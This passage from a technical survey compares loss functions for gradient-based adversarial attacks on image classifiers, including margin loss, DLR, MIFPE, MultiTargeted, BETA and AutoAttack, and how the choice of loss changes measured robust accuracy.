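The functions a defence applies can also cause numerical trouble. One defence based on error-correcting codes applied a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax in sequence, and attacking it with cross-entropy added a second logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked with the margin loss, which reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. They reduced it to below 5% by attacking each wrong class separately, restarting five times and keeping any error found along the way.

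### Dividing by another logit difference

Croce and Hein proposed an objective whose value doesn't depend on the scale at all, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss. Write z_(1), z_(2), … for the logits sorted from largest to smallest. Then

DLR = (the margin loss) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The targeted version, which aims for a chosen wrong class t, is

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

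The untargeted version needs at least three classes and the targeted one at least four. The targeted version has a different denominator because dividing by z_(1) − z_(3) would always give −1 when the true class ranks first and t ranks third, so the attack would have no gradient.

Take four classes with logits 6, 4, 1 and 0, of which the first is true, and let the third be the target.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Targeted DLR |
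|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.135 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.909 |
| 16, 14, 11, 10 (10 added) | 0.135 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.909 |
| 600, 400, 100, 0 (multiplied by 100) | 0 in single precision | −200 | −0.4 | −0.909 |

Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by a positive constant, leaves DLR unchanged because the constant cancels. The denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so DLR has the same sign as the margin loss. It lies between −1 and 0 for correctly classified inputs. If the second logit rises from 4 to 7, the classifier makes an error and DLR becomes 1/6. Maximizing DLR exactly would therefore find an error whenever one exists with a positive margin loss.

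The denominator does change the search, however, because DLR can also rise when the third-largest logit falls. If the logits go from 6, 4, 1, 0 to 6, 4, 0, 0, DLR rises from −0.4 to −0.333, although the second class is no closer to overtaking the first. Croce and Hein consider this normalisation useful because it favours points where the second class is close to the first and the third is far behind.

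An attack's loss doesn't have to be scale-invariant to work on a model with large logits. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies the gradient of the margin loss by 1,000, which leaves a sign step unchanged. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, the best fixed-step attack with DLR, a scale-invariant loss, left an accuracy of 44.45%, while the margin loss lowered it further, to 40.21%. Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient of the margin loss too.

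Scale matters more to an attacker who can't see the gradients and compares scores between queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence against such attackers that multiplies the logits by a random positive factor. The predicted label stays the same, but the objective can appear to rise or fall when the attack has made no progress. If all the logits behind a reply are multiplied by the same factor, and the attacker receives all the probabilities at full precision, the attacker can get round the defence by computing DLR from the logarithms of the probabilities. Differences between these logarithms equal the logit differences times the factor, which cancels because DLR is a ratio of such differences.

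### Rescaling the logits at every step

Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before every gradient computation:

MIFPE = cross-entropy of the logits T × z / Δ, with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2) and T around 1

The attack treats Δ as a constant when differentiating, so Δ adds no gradient, unlike DLR's denominator. With T = 1, the top two logits are 1 apart after rescaling. While the classifier is still correct, the strongest wrong class therefore has e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the true class's probability, however confident the original model was.

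On Atzmon and colleagues' model, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.06% with MIFPE and 40.07% with the margin loss. Rounding to zero explains why cross-entropy failed, and both MIFPE and the margin loss fix the problem.

Yu and Xu also blame smaller rounding errors for failures on models whose gradients don't vanish. One example is a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, where the top logit never leads by more than 10. The model's accuracy was 55.21% under the cross-entropy attack and 53.22% under MIFPE. When they fixed the rescaled lead at different values of T, the attack worked best near T = 1, where they had also calculated that the relative error in the gradient was smallest.

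But Yu and Xu also repeated the test in half, single and double precision, and the accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. Double precision is about 500 million times finer than single precision, so using it should have closed much of the two-point gap if rounding caused most of that gap. They conclude that more precision isn't a practical remedy. It seems at least as likely that rounding isn't the main problem on this model, and that MIFPE helps because it redistributes the weights among the wrong classes.

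Suppose an attack has brought one wrong class's logit to 0.01 below the true class's, while eight others are 0.5 below it. In the cross-entropy gradient, the closest class has only 17% of the total weight on wrong classes. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 100, which increases the gaps to 1 and 50 and gives the closest class almost all of that weight. This effect, which doesn't involve rounding, would fit Yu and Xu's observation that failed cross-entropy attacks quickly reached the decision boundary and stayed there, while MIFPE attacks on the same images crossed it.

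They also report that attacks get stronger when more logits contribute to the gradient, and take this as an argument against the margin loss and DLR. However, they removed logits from the gradient by scaling up all the logits until the smaller probabilities rounded to zero. This also changes the weights of the remaining classes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of logits.

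In 2025, Yu, Xu and three others replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value that the attack recomputes at every step. The attack chooses T to minimise an upper bound on the relative error, which amounts to maximising (1 − p_y)/Δ × T, with p_y taken after rescaling. With two classes, the best T is always about 1.28, close to the earlier choice. The precision of the number format affects the size of the bound but not the best T, which is another reason to doubt that better arithmetic explains why the method works. The new version always improved on MIFPE by less than 0.2 percentage points, if at all, and it was slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

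This newer work keeps the 2023 diagnosis, but some of the same people wrote it, and it doesn't test that diagnosis against the alternative. It also doesn't account for every missed error. On one MNIST model, the 2025 attack left accuracy at 86.59%, while the lowest known figure, from a much larger set of attacks, was 82.93%. Yu and Xu had already acknowledged that floating-point errors are not the only reason gradient attacks fail.

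Cross-entropy fails in the two-pixel example for one of the other reasons. The lead at the centre is exactly 1, so MIFPE with T = 1 leaves the logits unchanged, and its first two steps go to the correctly classified corner, as with ordinary cross-entropy. With T = 2, class 2 would have enough of the weight to turn the first step downwards, and the attack would find the error.

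## What do logit-difference objectives guarantee, and where do they fail?

Unlike cross-entropy, the margin loss always has its maximum at a misclassified input if the perturbation set contains one. But gradient ascent can stop at a lower local maximum, depending on where it starts.

### The guarantee at the maximum

The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class scores strictly higher than the true class. Its maximum over the perturbation set is therefore positive exactly when some input in that set is misclassified in this way. If ties also count as errors, the condition is that the maximum is at least zero.

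This holds for any number of classes and any network, however irregular. It also allows the attacker to split the search by class, because

max over inputs of (max over i of d_i) = max over i of (max over inputs of d_i)

In a table of logit differences with a row for every allowed input and a column for every wrong class, both sides of the equation equal the largest entry. An attacker can therefore maximise the margin loss directly, or maximise each logit difference separately and keep the largest result. The two methods agree if the search is perfect, but they may not with gradient ascent.

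### Climbing towards the wrong class

At each point, the gradient of the margin loss is the gradient of the largest logit difference there. If class 2 has the largest difference at the starting point, the attack will move in a direction that increases that difference, even if only class 3 can ever overtake the correct class.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input number and three classes. Numbers that fit their drawing, with the change t running from −1 to 1, are

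d_2 = −1 + 0.8t and d_3 = −1 − 1.2t

The logit difference d_2 increases to the right but reaches only −0.2. The difference d_3 increases to the left and reaches 0.2 at the left end, where the classifier makes an error. The margin loss is the larger of the two, so its graph is a V with its minimum at t = 0. An attack that starts to the right of zero climbs to the right end and fails, while one that starts to the left reaches the left end and succeeds. Each run from a random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If one run maximises d_2 and the other d_3, the second always reaches the left end, so the pair always succeeds.

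In a harder version by Gowal and colleagues, two restarts on the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time, so class 3 leads at about 13% of the starting points. The attack would need about 32 restarts for a 99% chance of success, while two runs, one per class, are still enough.

The margin loss can fail in the same way in the two-pixel example. The margin-loss attack that started at the centre found the error because class 2 has the larger logit difference there. Class 3 has the larger one in just under a fifth of the square, near the top left. From that region, sign steps on the margin loss go up and right to u = v = 1, where both logit differences are −0.1. Whether the attack leaves that corner depends on how the code breaks the tie between classes 2 and 3. A run that maximises d_2 reaches the error from any starting point.

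Following the leading wrong class also has advantages. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tests fixing the target class early in attacks that have no access to gradients. With random search on an image classifier, fixing the target raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0% when the objective was cross-entropy. With the margin loss, the rate was 98.7% either way, because that loss already tracks the leading wrong class at every step. But the method fixes whichever wrong class leads at the time, which may never overtake the correct one, and avoiding this requires trying the other classes too.

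### One run for each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues call their attack MultiTargeted. It is ordinary PGD with a different objective for each restart:

1. List the wrong classes to target, normally all K − 1.
2. Take the next target t on the list and pick a random starting point in the perturbation set.
3. Run PGD for a fixed number of steps to maximise d_t = z_t − z_y.
4. Check at every step whether the classifier gives any wrong label, not only t. If it does, stop.
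5. Otherwise move on to the next target, and go through the whole list again for as long as restarts remain.

Each run targets one class, but the attack as a whole is untargeted because it accepts any misclassification. Carlini and Wagner had already attacked every wrong class in turn and reported the result for the easiest one, which they called the best case. Tramèr and colleagues later used the method against published defences, with 100 steps per class.

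MultiTargeted computes one gradient per step, so the total is the number of steps times the restarts per target times the number of targets. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a thorough version with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class. This takes up to 36,000 gradient computations per image on a ten-class problem, and nearly four million on a 1,000-class problem. Gowal and colleagues therefore allow the attack to target only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. They also compare attacks using the same number of gradient computations, so if MultiTargeted has nine targets, they give the single-objective attack nine times as many restarts.

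To see how often the choice matters, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers that each take one number as input. They drew the weights and biases uniformly from −1 to 1, set the original input to 0 and allowed the attack to change it by up to 1. The class with the highest logit at 0 was treated as the true class. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, while MultiTargeted found one in all of them.

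PGD succeeded on 92.39% of the cases where only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and on 100% of the cases where both were. When both are reachable, PGD always succeeds because if the two lines slope in opposite directions, each end of the interval is an error, and if they slope the same way, every run climbs to the same end. The percentages imply that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable wrong class. Gowal and colleagues found the same pattern with more classes and point out that good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes. Ordinary PGD would then do worst on the models that are hardest to break, although random lines are only a rough guide to trained networks.

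### The theorem for locally linear models

Gowal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack. They state three premises:

- The perturbation set is convex, so the straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside it. Per-pixel limits and Euclidean balls both qualify.
- The classifier is exactly linear within this set, with logits Wx + b for the same W and b throughout.
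- The attack has at least K − 1 restarts, one for each wrong class.

The proof also requires each run to reach the maximum of its own logit difference. This is a mild assumption, because a linear function on a convex set has no local maxima below the global one, but it does depend on the optimiser. Sign steps reach the maximum under a per-pixel limit. On a Euclidean ball they can end at the wrong point, because they change every pixel equally, while the best perturbation changes the most sensitive pixels most.

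Under these conditions, each of the K − 1 runs finds the maximum for its class, and the largest of these is the maximum of the margin loss. Ordinary PGD isn't guaranteed to find it, because the margin loss is a maximum of several linear functions and can have a separate local maximum for each.

However, the theorem makes the stronger claim that no allowed input has a higher surrogate loss than the one MultiTargeted finds, and its proof treats the margin loss and cross-entropy together. The claim fails for cross-entropy, as shown by the triangle of reachable outputs with corners A = (−0.1, −0.1), B = (0.3, −2) and C = (−2, 0.3). This example meets the premises exactly if the classifier has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, and logits 0, x_1 and x_2, and the triangle itself is the perturbation set. The run for class 2 then ends at B and the run for class 3 at C.

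| Measure | Highest value in the triangle | Value at B or C | Is MultiTargeted optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Margin loss | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |
| Cross-entropy | 1.033, at A | 0.910 | no |

The proof assumes that the highest loss lies where a single logit difference is highest. This is true of the margin loss, but cross-entropy can be higher at an input such as A, where several differences are moderately high at once. The same mismatch occurs with Robey and colleagues' linear classifier, where the perturbation set is an ordinary disc. It matters to anyone who wants the worst-case cross-entropy itself, but not to someone looking for errors, because the classifier is correct on the input with the higher cross-entropy.

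### Proposition 1 and the Best Targeted Attack

Robey and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity. Their Proposition 1 is about the wrong class j and the allowed perturbation that together give the highest logit difference. If that difference is positive, the perturbation causes an error. If it is zero or negative, no allowed perturbation does (they don't count ties as errors). This is the same guarantee as for the margin loss, with the class as a second variable.

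The resulting attack, the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), keeps a separate perturbation for each wrong class and updates each one with a standard optimiser to raise that class's logit difference. After each update, it projects the perturbation back into the allowed set and the valid range of pixel values. It then returns the final perturbation with the largest logit difference. BETA is almost the same as MultiTargeted with one restart per class. The main difference is that BETA compares the final logit differences, whereas MultiTargeted stops at the first error.

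Robey and colleagues correctly note that Gowal and colleagues' theorem holds only for linear functions, whereas Proposition 1 holds for any function. But the theorem describes where gradient ascent ends after K − 1 runs, while Proposition 1 describes the global maximum and assumes we have found it. Gradient ascent finds the global maximum on a linear classifier, but finding it with certainty on a deep network amounts to exact verification, which is NP-hard.

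Robey and colleagues also write that the attacker can maximise the classification error directly with first-order methods, without relaxation. The reformulation is exact, but first-order methods guarantee at most a local maximum. If an attack misses an adversarial example that exists, Proposition 1 therefore rules out a misleading objective as the cause, but the search may still have failed.

### When a single margin loss does better

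Trying each class separately can even make the search worse. In the following example, the network is nonlinear. As one input, t, goes from 0 to 1, the network's logit differences change linearly between the values shown.

| t | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_2 | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| d_3 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The classifier is wrong only between t = 0.9 and t = 1. A run that maximises d_2 stops at the peak of d_2, at t = 0.7, where the classifier is still right. A run that maximises d_3 succeeds from any start above t = 0.4, but from a lower start it moves left and gets stuck at t = 0. With random starts, at least one of the two runs succeeds about 64% of the time.

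The margin loss succeeds from every starting point. On the left, class 2 has the largest logit difference, and the attack moves right to increase it until t is about 0.63. From there class 3 has the largest difference, which is already increasing, so the attack continues right until it reaches the error. Switching between classes was the weakness in Gowal and colleagues' toy example, but here it lets the attack get past the dip in d_3.

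Gowal and colleagues acknowledge this point. They give two nearly identical examples of a linear classifier whose perturbation set is not convex. In one, the margin loss succeeds from more starting points than the separate runs do, and shifting the input slightly reverses the result. For deep networks, they suggest that MultiTargeted keeps its advantage if the set of reachable logits is convex. Convexity is not enough, however, because the theorem requires logit differences that are linear in the pixels. With two classes there is only one logit difference, and its reachable values always form an interval, which is convex. But the difference can still rise and fall many times as the pixels change, so an ascent can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

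How close real networks come to linearity seems to depend on the dataset. Gowal and colleagues collected the gradients of all the logits at a hundred random points around test images and checked whether they pointed in a few shared directions, as a linear model's would. The gradients nearly did for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, but not for an MNIST model. With the same amount of computation, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on the CIFAR-10 models, and ordinary PGD was stronger on the MNIST model. Croce and Hein also found targeted attacks weaker than untargeted ones on MNIST. As a precaution, the margin loss can be added to the list of objectives, as Gowal and colleagues do in a combined attack. On a ten-class problem this makes ten objectives instead of nine, which takes about 11% more computation.

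### When one logit swamps the other

The gradient of a logit difference is the sum of two terms, the gradient of the wrong class's logit and the negative gradient of the true class's logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure that occurs when these terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

Their toy example has two classes and a single input number, which the attack can change by up to 2 in either direction. At the original input, moving right lowers the true logit z_1 steeply, while moving left raises the wrong logit z_2 gently. An attack on z_2 − z_1 therefore follows the steeper slope right to +2, where the classifier is still correct. The classifier's error is at −2, and an attack that only raised z_2 would find it. MultiTargeted doesn't help, because with one wrong class it is the same as ordinary PGD on the margin loss.

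Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance with a ratio. They consider only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs, and group them by which term is larger in magnitude. They add up the magnitude of the margin-loss gradient in each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. For example, suppose the two terms are 0.1 and −0.9 at one pixel, 0.5 and −0.3 at a second, and 0.4 and 0.2 at a third. The net gradients at the first two pixels are −0.8 and 0.2, and the third is excluded because its terms have the same sign, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ma and colleagues caution that the ratio does not measure robustness and cannot predict how much an attack will overestimate it.

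This occurs in trained networks. On four published CIFAR-10 defences, 20 steps of PGD that only raised the strongest wrong logit caused more misclassifications than 20 steps on the full margin loss, but the full margin loss did better on a model with standard adversarial training. Since both attacks used the same step size, the comparison is good evidence that the true class's logit misdirected the attack on the four defences.

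The usual warning signs of a failing attack don't appear on these four defences. Pintor and colleagues recommend checking that the attack always succeeds without the limit ε, and here it did. More restarts helped little. For a defence called adversarial interpolation, accuracy on 1,000 test pictures was still 70.70% after 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Ma and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy to 45.07% on the full test set.

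One cause is label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suggest that this flattens the gradients of the wrong classes' logits and leaves the true class's logit to dominate. They trained the same architecture adversarially with and without label smoothing. Under PGD, smoothing appeared to raise robust accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under their attack, accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the apparent gain came from smoothing making PGD less effective.

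Their remedy is the margin decomposition attack, which works in two stages:

1. For the first 20 of 100 steps, maximise one term alone. Alternate restarts raise the strongest wrong logit and lower the true one.
2. For the remaining 80 steps, maximise the full margin loss from the point reached.

The first stage only supplies a better starting point, so the final objective still reaches its maximum at a misclassified input whenever the allowed perturbations include one. A version for many classes repeats this for each wrong class in turn.

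It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from splitting the loss. The new attack starts with steps of 2ε, twenty times the step size of the PGD baseline, and Ma and colleagues report that large initial steps help considerably. With its two stages reversed, the attack still succeeded on 43.17% of test images against the adversarial interpolation defense, compared with 45.18% in the normal order and about 17% for PGD.

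Their comparison of attacks that try every class supports the same conclusion. On adversarial interpolation, MultiTargeted with a small fixed step left accuracy at 66.30%, so one run per class doesn't by itself overcome imbalanced gradients. Splitting each logit difference lowered accuracy to 37.54%, but targeted DLR reached 37.53% without splitting, using a self-adjusting step size. These two attacks were within 0.1 points of each other on most of the 17 models, although splitting lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and about 1.5 points more than targeted DLR on three of the other defences with imbalanced gradients.

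Splitting the loss into separate terms also has a theoretical problem. Adding the same function of the pixels to every logit changes the gradients of those terms, but not the predictions, probabilities or logit differences. In Ma and colleagues' toy example, subtracting z_1 from both logits makes the true logit constantly zero and the wrong logit equal to the margin loss. The classifier's predictions stay the same, but an attack that only raises the wrong logit now moves right, to +2, and misses the misclassified input. Splitting the loss therefore works only if training happens to have divided the difference between the two logits in a useful way.

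### Choosing targets when there are many classes

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so targeting every wrong class takes 999 runs per picture, more computation than most people can spare. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 random targets instead. Croce and Hein's targeted attacks use the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. Using fewer targets often weakens the attack only slightly, and Gowal and colleagues found that targeting the top two was enough to beat ordinary PGD on three of their four CIFAR-10 models.

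The shortcut can miss errors. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet pictures that withstood Croce and Hein's full set of attacks but were misclassified when attacks targeted other classes, ranked 18th and 52nd by score. Two selected pictures don't show how common such misses are. They can happen because a class's original score shows how far behind it starts, but not how much an attack can close the gap. In the two-pixel example, d_2 can rise by at most 1.3 from its value at the centre and d_3 by 1.9. If they had started at −1.4 and −1.8, only class 3 could have won, and an attack that targeted only the top-ranked wrong class, class 2, would have missed it.

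To save time, *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) preselects the likeliest targets, attacks them in order of predicted probability and stops at the first success. Stopping early saves time only on pictures that the attack breaks, so it saves less on more robust models. Suppose a model has ten classes and attacking the first target breaks 550 of 1,000 pictures, while the other 450 are robust. With early stopping, trying up to nine targets per picture takes 4,600 runs instead of 9,000, and 4,050 of the 4,600 go to the robust pictures.

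### Between the margin loss and cross-entropy

Some objectives combine the margin loss's reliable maximum with cross-entropy's use of all the logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the probability-margin loss:

probability margin = (the highest probability of any wrong class) − p_y

It lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the margin loss, so whenever a strict error exists, any point that exactly maximizes it is also an error. In the triangle, it is −0.034 at A and 0.141 at B and C.

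Xie and colleagues show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one for lowering the true class's probability and one for raising the strongest wrong class's. Rearranging the terms shows how it relates to the margin loss. If m is the strongest wrong class,

gradient of probability margin = p_m × (gradient of margin loss) + (p_y − p_m) × (gradient of cross-entropy)

While the true class is well ahead, cross-entropy has the larger weight and the other wrong classes influence the direction. As the strongest wrong class catches up, the weight on cross-entropy shrinks, and at a tie the direction is exactly that of the margin loss. At the centre of the two-pixel square, the gradient is (0.401, −0.017), so the first sign step goes right and down, towards the error. A step using cross-entropy alone would have gone up.

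The probability margin shares one of cross-entropy's weaknesses. When the true class is nearly certain, both weighted terms are tiny, and they round to zero on a model whose logits are thousands apart. The probability margin lowered measured accuracy slightly further than the margin loss did on the adversarially trained models that Xie and colleagues tested. They also use it in a two-stage attack modelled on margin decomposition, where the first stage either raises the wrong class's probability or lowers the true one's. Splitting probabilities avoids the theoretical difficulty with splitting logits, because adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

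Robey and colleagues describe another intermediate objective in an appendix, a smoothed version of the margin loss:

(1/μ) × ln(the sum over wrong classes of exp(μ × d_i))

The smoothed loss exceeds the margin loss by at most ln(K − 1)/μ, so the two are close when μ is large. Smoothing adds an entropy term, which is never negative, so the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the margin loss. They mistakenly call it a lower bound that preserves the attacker's guarantee. At μ = 1 the formula contains the same sum as cross-entropy and peaks at the same input. In the triangle, its maximum stays at the correctly classified corner A until μ reaches about 1.7. Their smoothed training method searches for each class's perturbation separately, so the fault doesn't affect that search. But an attack that maximised the smoothed loss over a single input would need a large enough μ to avoid the same failure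 as cross-entropy.

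## How much does the choice of objective change measured robustness?

On adversarially trained image classifiers, a short attack using cross-entropy typically gives a robust accuracy two to six percentage points higher than the strongest attacks do. Switching from one logit-difference objective to another usually changes measured robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Three objectives on the same networks

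*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) compared cross-entropy, DLR (the margin loss divided by another logit difference) and targeted DLR as objectives for attacking networks trained to resist attacks. Every attack used Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and each run took 100 gradient steps from one starting point. The table gives the results for WRN-28-10, a 28-layer image network, when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs.

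| Data set | Classes | Accuracy without attack (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | DLR (%) | Targeted DLR (%) | Seconds: cross-entropy / targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.44 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.29 | 272 / 1,938 |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.56 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.02 | 732 / 4,965 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.58 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.81 | 213 / 1,241 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 65.19 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.28 | 648 / 3,294 |

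Cross-entropy and DLR use the same amount of computation in this study, so the difference of two to five points between them comes from the objective. The further 0.8 to 2.2 points between DLR and targeted DLR may partly reflect extra computation. The targeted attack makes up to nine runs per picture, one for each of nine wrong classes. It took only five to seven times as long as a single run, probably because it skips pictures on which an earlier run has already succeeded. A cross-entropy attack with nine restarts would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

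The objective matters less when the limit applies to the total Euclidean change. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, with a limit of 128/255, accuracy was 84.45% under the cross-entropy attack and 83.63% under targeted DLR. In 2020, Croce and Hein also found only marginal differences under Euclidean limits. With per-pixel limits, accuracy in their tests averaged 54.00% over 43 networks for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR. Some of those networks had defences that disrupt gradients, and the model with logits thousands apart, on which cross-entropy stalled, adds almost a point to the average gap by itself.

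### A cross-entropy start for DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tried to match the targeted attack with the compute of a single run. Their simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy for the gradient at the starting point and DLR for every later gradient.

Only one gradient in a hundred comes from cross-entropy, but it can matter because it sets the direction of APGD's first step, which has size 2ε. A sign step of that size moves every pixel with a non-zero derivative to one end of its allowed range, wherever the run started. The cross-entropy gradient therefore determines which corner of the perturbation set the DLR search starts from.

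A refined version adds a few steps before the main search. At each of them the attack takes the class t that currently ranks tenth and maximises the negative of targeted DLR:

(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the input away from class t. While the classifier is still correct, the ratio also grows when the true class's logit falls or the third and fourth logits rise, so these steps make more of the other classes reachable. The attack switches to ordinary DLR once the tenth-ranked classes stop changing.

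| Data set | DLR start, then cross-entropy (%) | Cross-entropy start, then DLR (%) | Refined version (%) | Targeted DLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.55 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| SVHN | 67.51 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.01 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| TinyImageNet | 36.45 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

On three of the four data sets, the refined hybrid came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack and took a seventh to a fifth of the time. On the fourth, SVHN, it fell 0.70 points short.

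Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy is weaker than DLR alone because the attack spends all its remaining steps increasing cross-entropy, and the inputs with the highest cross-entropy aren't necessarily misclassified. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy suits the start and DLR the main search. Their results support using DLR for the main search better than they support starting with cross-entropy. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy also beat using cross-entropy throughout on all eight networks where they tried both, by 0.33 to 1.05 points, so the gain may come from combining two objectives in either order.

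Starting with cross-entropy can also weaken the attack. In the two-pixel example, a DLR step of 2ε from the centre goes straight to the misclassified corner, whereas a cross-entropy step goes to u = v = 1, where the two wrong classes tie and DLR can get stuck.

### How AutoAttack hides a weak objective

Many published robustness figures come from AutoAttack, in which Croce and Hein combine four attacks:

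1. APGD on cross-entropy, in a single run.
2. APGD on targeted DLR, with one run for each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, again for nine classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search without gradients, which may query the classifier 5,000 times.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack take 100 steps per run. AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. This protects the estimate when one attack fails completely, as cross-entropy did on the model with huge logits. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

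But the same rule means we can't judge one objective from the combined figure. Suppose a strong attack breaks 320 of 1,000 pictures and a weak one breaks 290 of those 320. Together they break 320, the same number as the strong attack alone, and improving the weak attack doesn't change that total until it breaks a picture the strong one misses.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results show that combining attacks can hide most of the difference between objectives. On the CIFAR-10 network, DLR alone was 2.05 points stronger than cross-entropy. When they combined each with targeted DLR, accuracy was 67.31% and 67.27%, a difference of four images in 10,000. They suggest replacing the untargeted DLR attack in AutoAttack with their hybrid, although the standard version doesn't include that attack. Their figures also suggest that the hybrid has little benefit. When combined with targeted DLR, the refined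 hybrid lowered accuracy from 67.27% to 67.25% and saved 12 of 2,092 seconds.

### Is BETA cheaper than AutoAttack?

Robey and colleagues tested BETA, which maximises each logit difference separately, on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust network kept 70.78% accuracy under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. Across all nine, accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA, which took only 30 steps per class and ran 5.11 times faster on average.

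BETA is faster than AutoAttack, but that doesn't show that its objective takes less computation. BETA computes 30 gradients for each of nine wrong classes, or 270 per picture. AutoAttack's two APGD parts can need 1,000 between them, before FAB and Square Attack begin. Robey and colleagues also ran APGD on targeted DLR with 30 steps, which needs the same number of gradients as BETA, and it equalled or beat BETA on every network. On the most robust network, it left 70.75% of pictures correctly classified. They give no running times for it.

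Most of the saving therefore probably comes from taking fewer steps and leaving out the other attacks. This works on networks whose gradients are informative, but Square Attack may be the only attack that finds the errors on a defence that disrupts gradients. Still, the comparison shows that an off-the-shelf optimiser with a simple logit difference can nearly match a more elaborate attack.

An attack with a better objective can still be weaker than ordinary PGD. In a smaller test in the same paper, on the last checkpoint of a network trained with PGD, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 40.21% for BETA with 10 steps per class and 42.62% for APGD.

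### Does the gap grow with the number of classes?

In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results, the gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR grows from 2.99 points on CIFAR-10 to 5.25 with 100 classes and 6.15 with 200. One would expect this because the range between the thresholds at ln 2 and ln K widens with more classes, which leaves more room for a correctly classified point to have the highest cross-entropy.

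SVHN also has ten classes, but its gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR is 4.25 points, larger than on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy and DLR differ by almost the same amount on both datasets, 2.06 points on SVHN and 2.05 on CIFAR-10. The larger gap on SVHN comes from DLR and targeted DLR, which differ by 2.19 points there and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks may follow the wrong class more often on SVHN, whichever objective they use.

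Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are stronger evidence against a simple trend. Xie and colleagues attacked 29 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and compared the results with AutoAttack's. The gaps below exclude two unusual networks that each mix two classifiers.

| Data set | Classes | Limit per pixel | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the pictures AutoAttack breaks |
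|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 2.15 to 3.00 | 8% to 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8/255 | 3.15 to 5.51 | 10% to 17% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | 2.00 to 3.60 | 8% to 14% |

The gap is no wider on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, though the tighter perturbation limit and different architectures make the comparison imperfect. Cross-entropy beat DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet networks, by up to 0.75 points. This fits the earlier point that only the serious rivals to the true class matter, however many classes there are.

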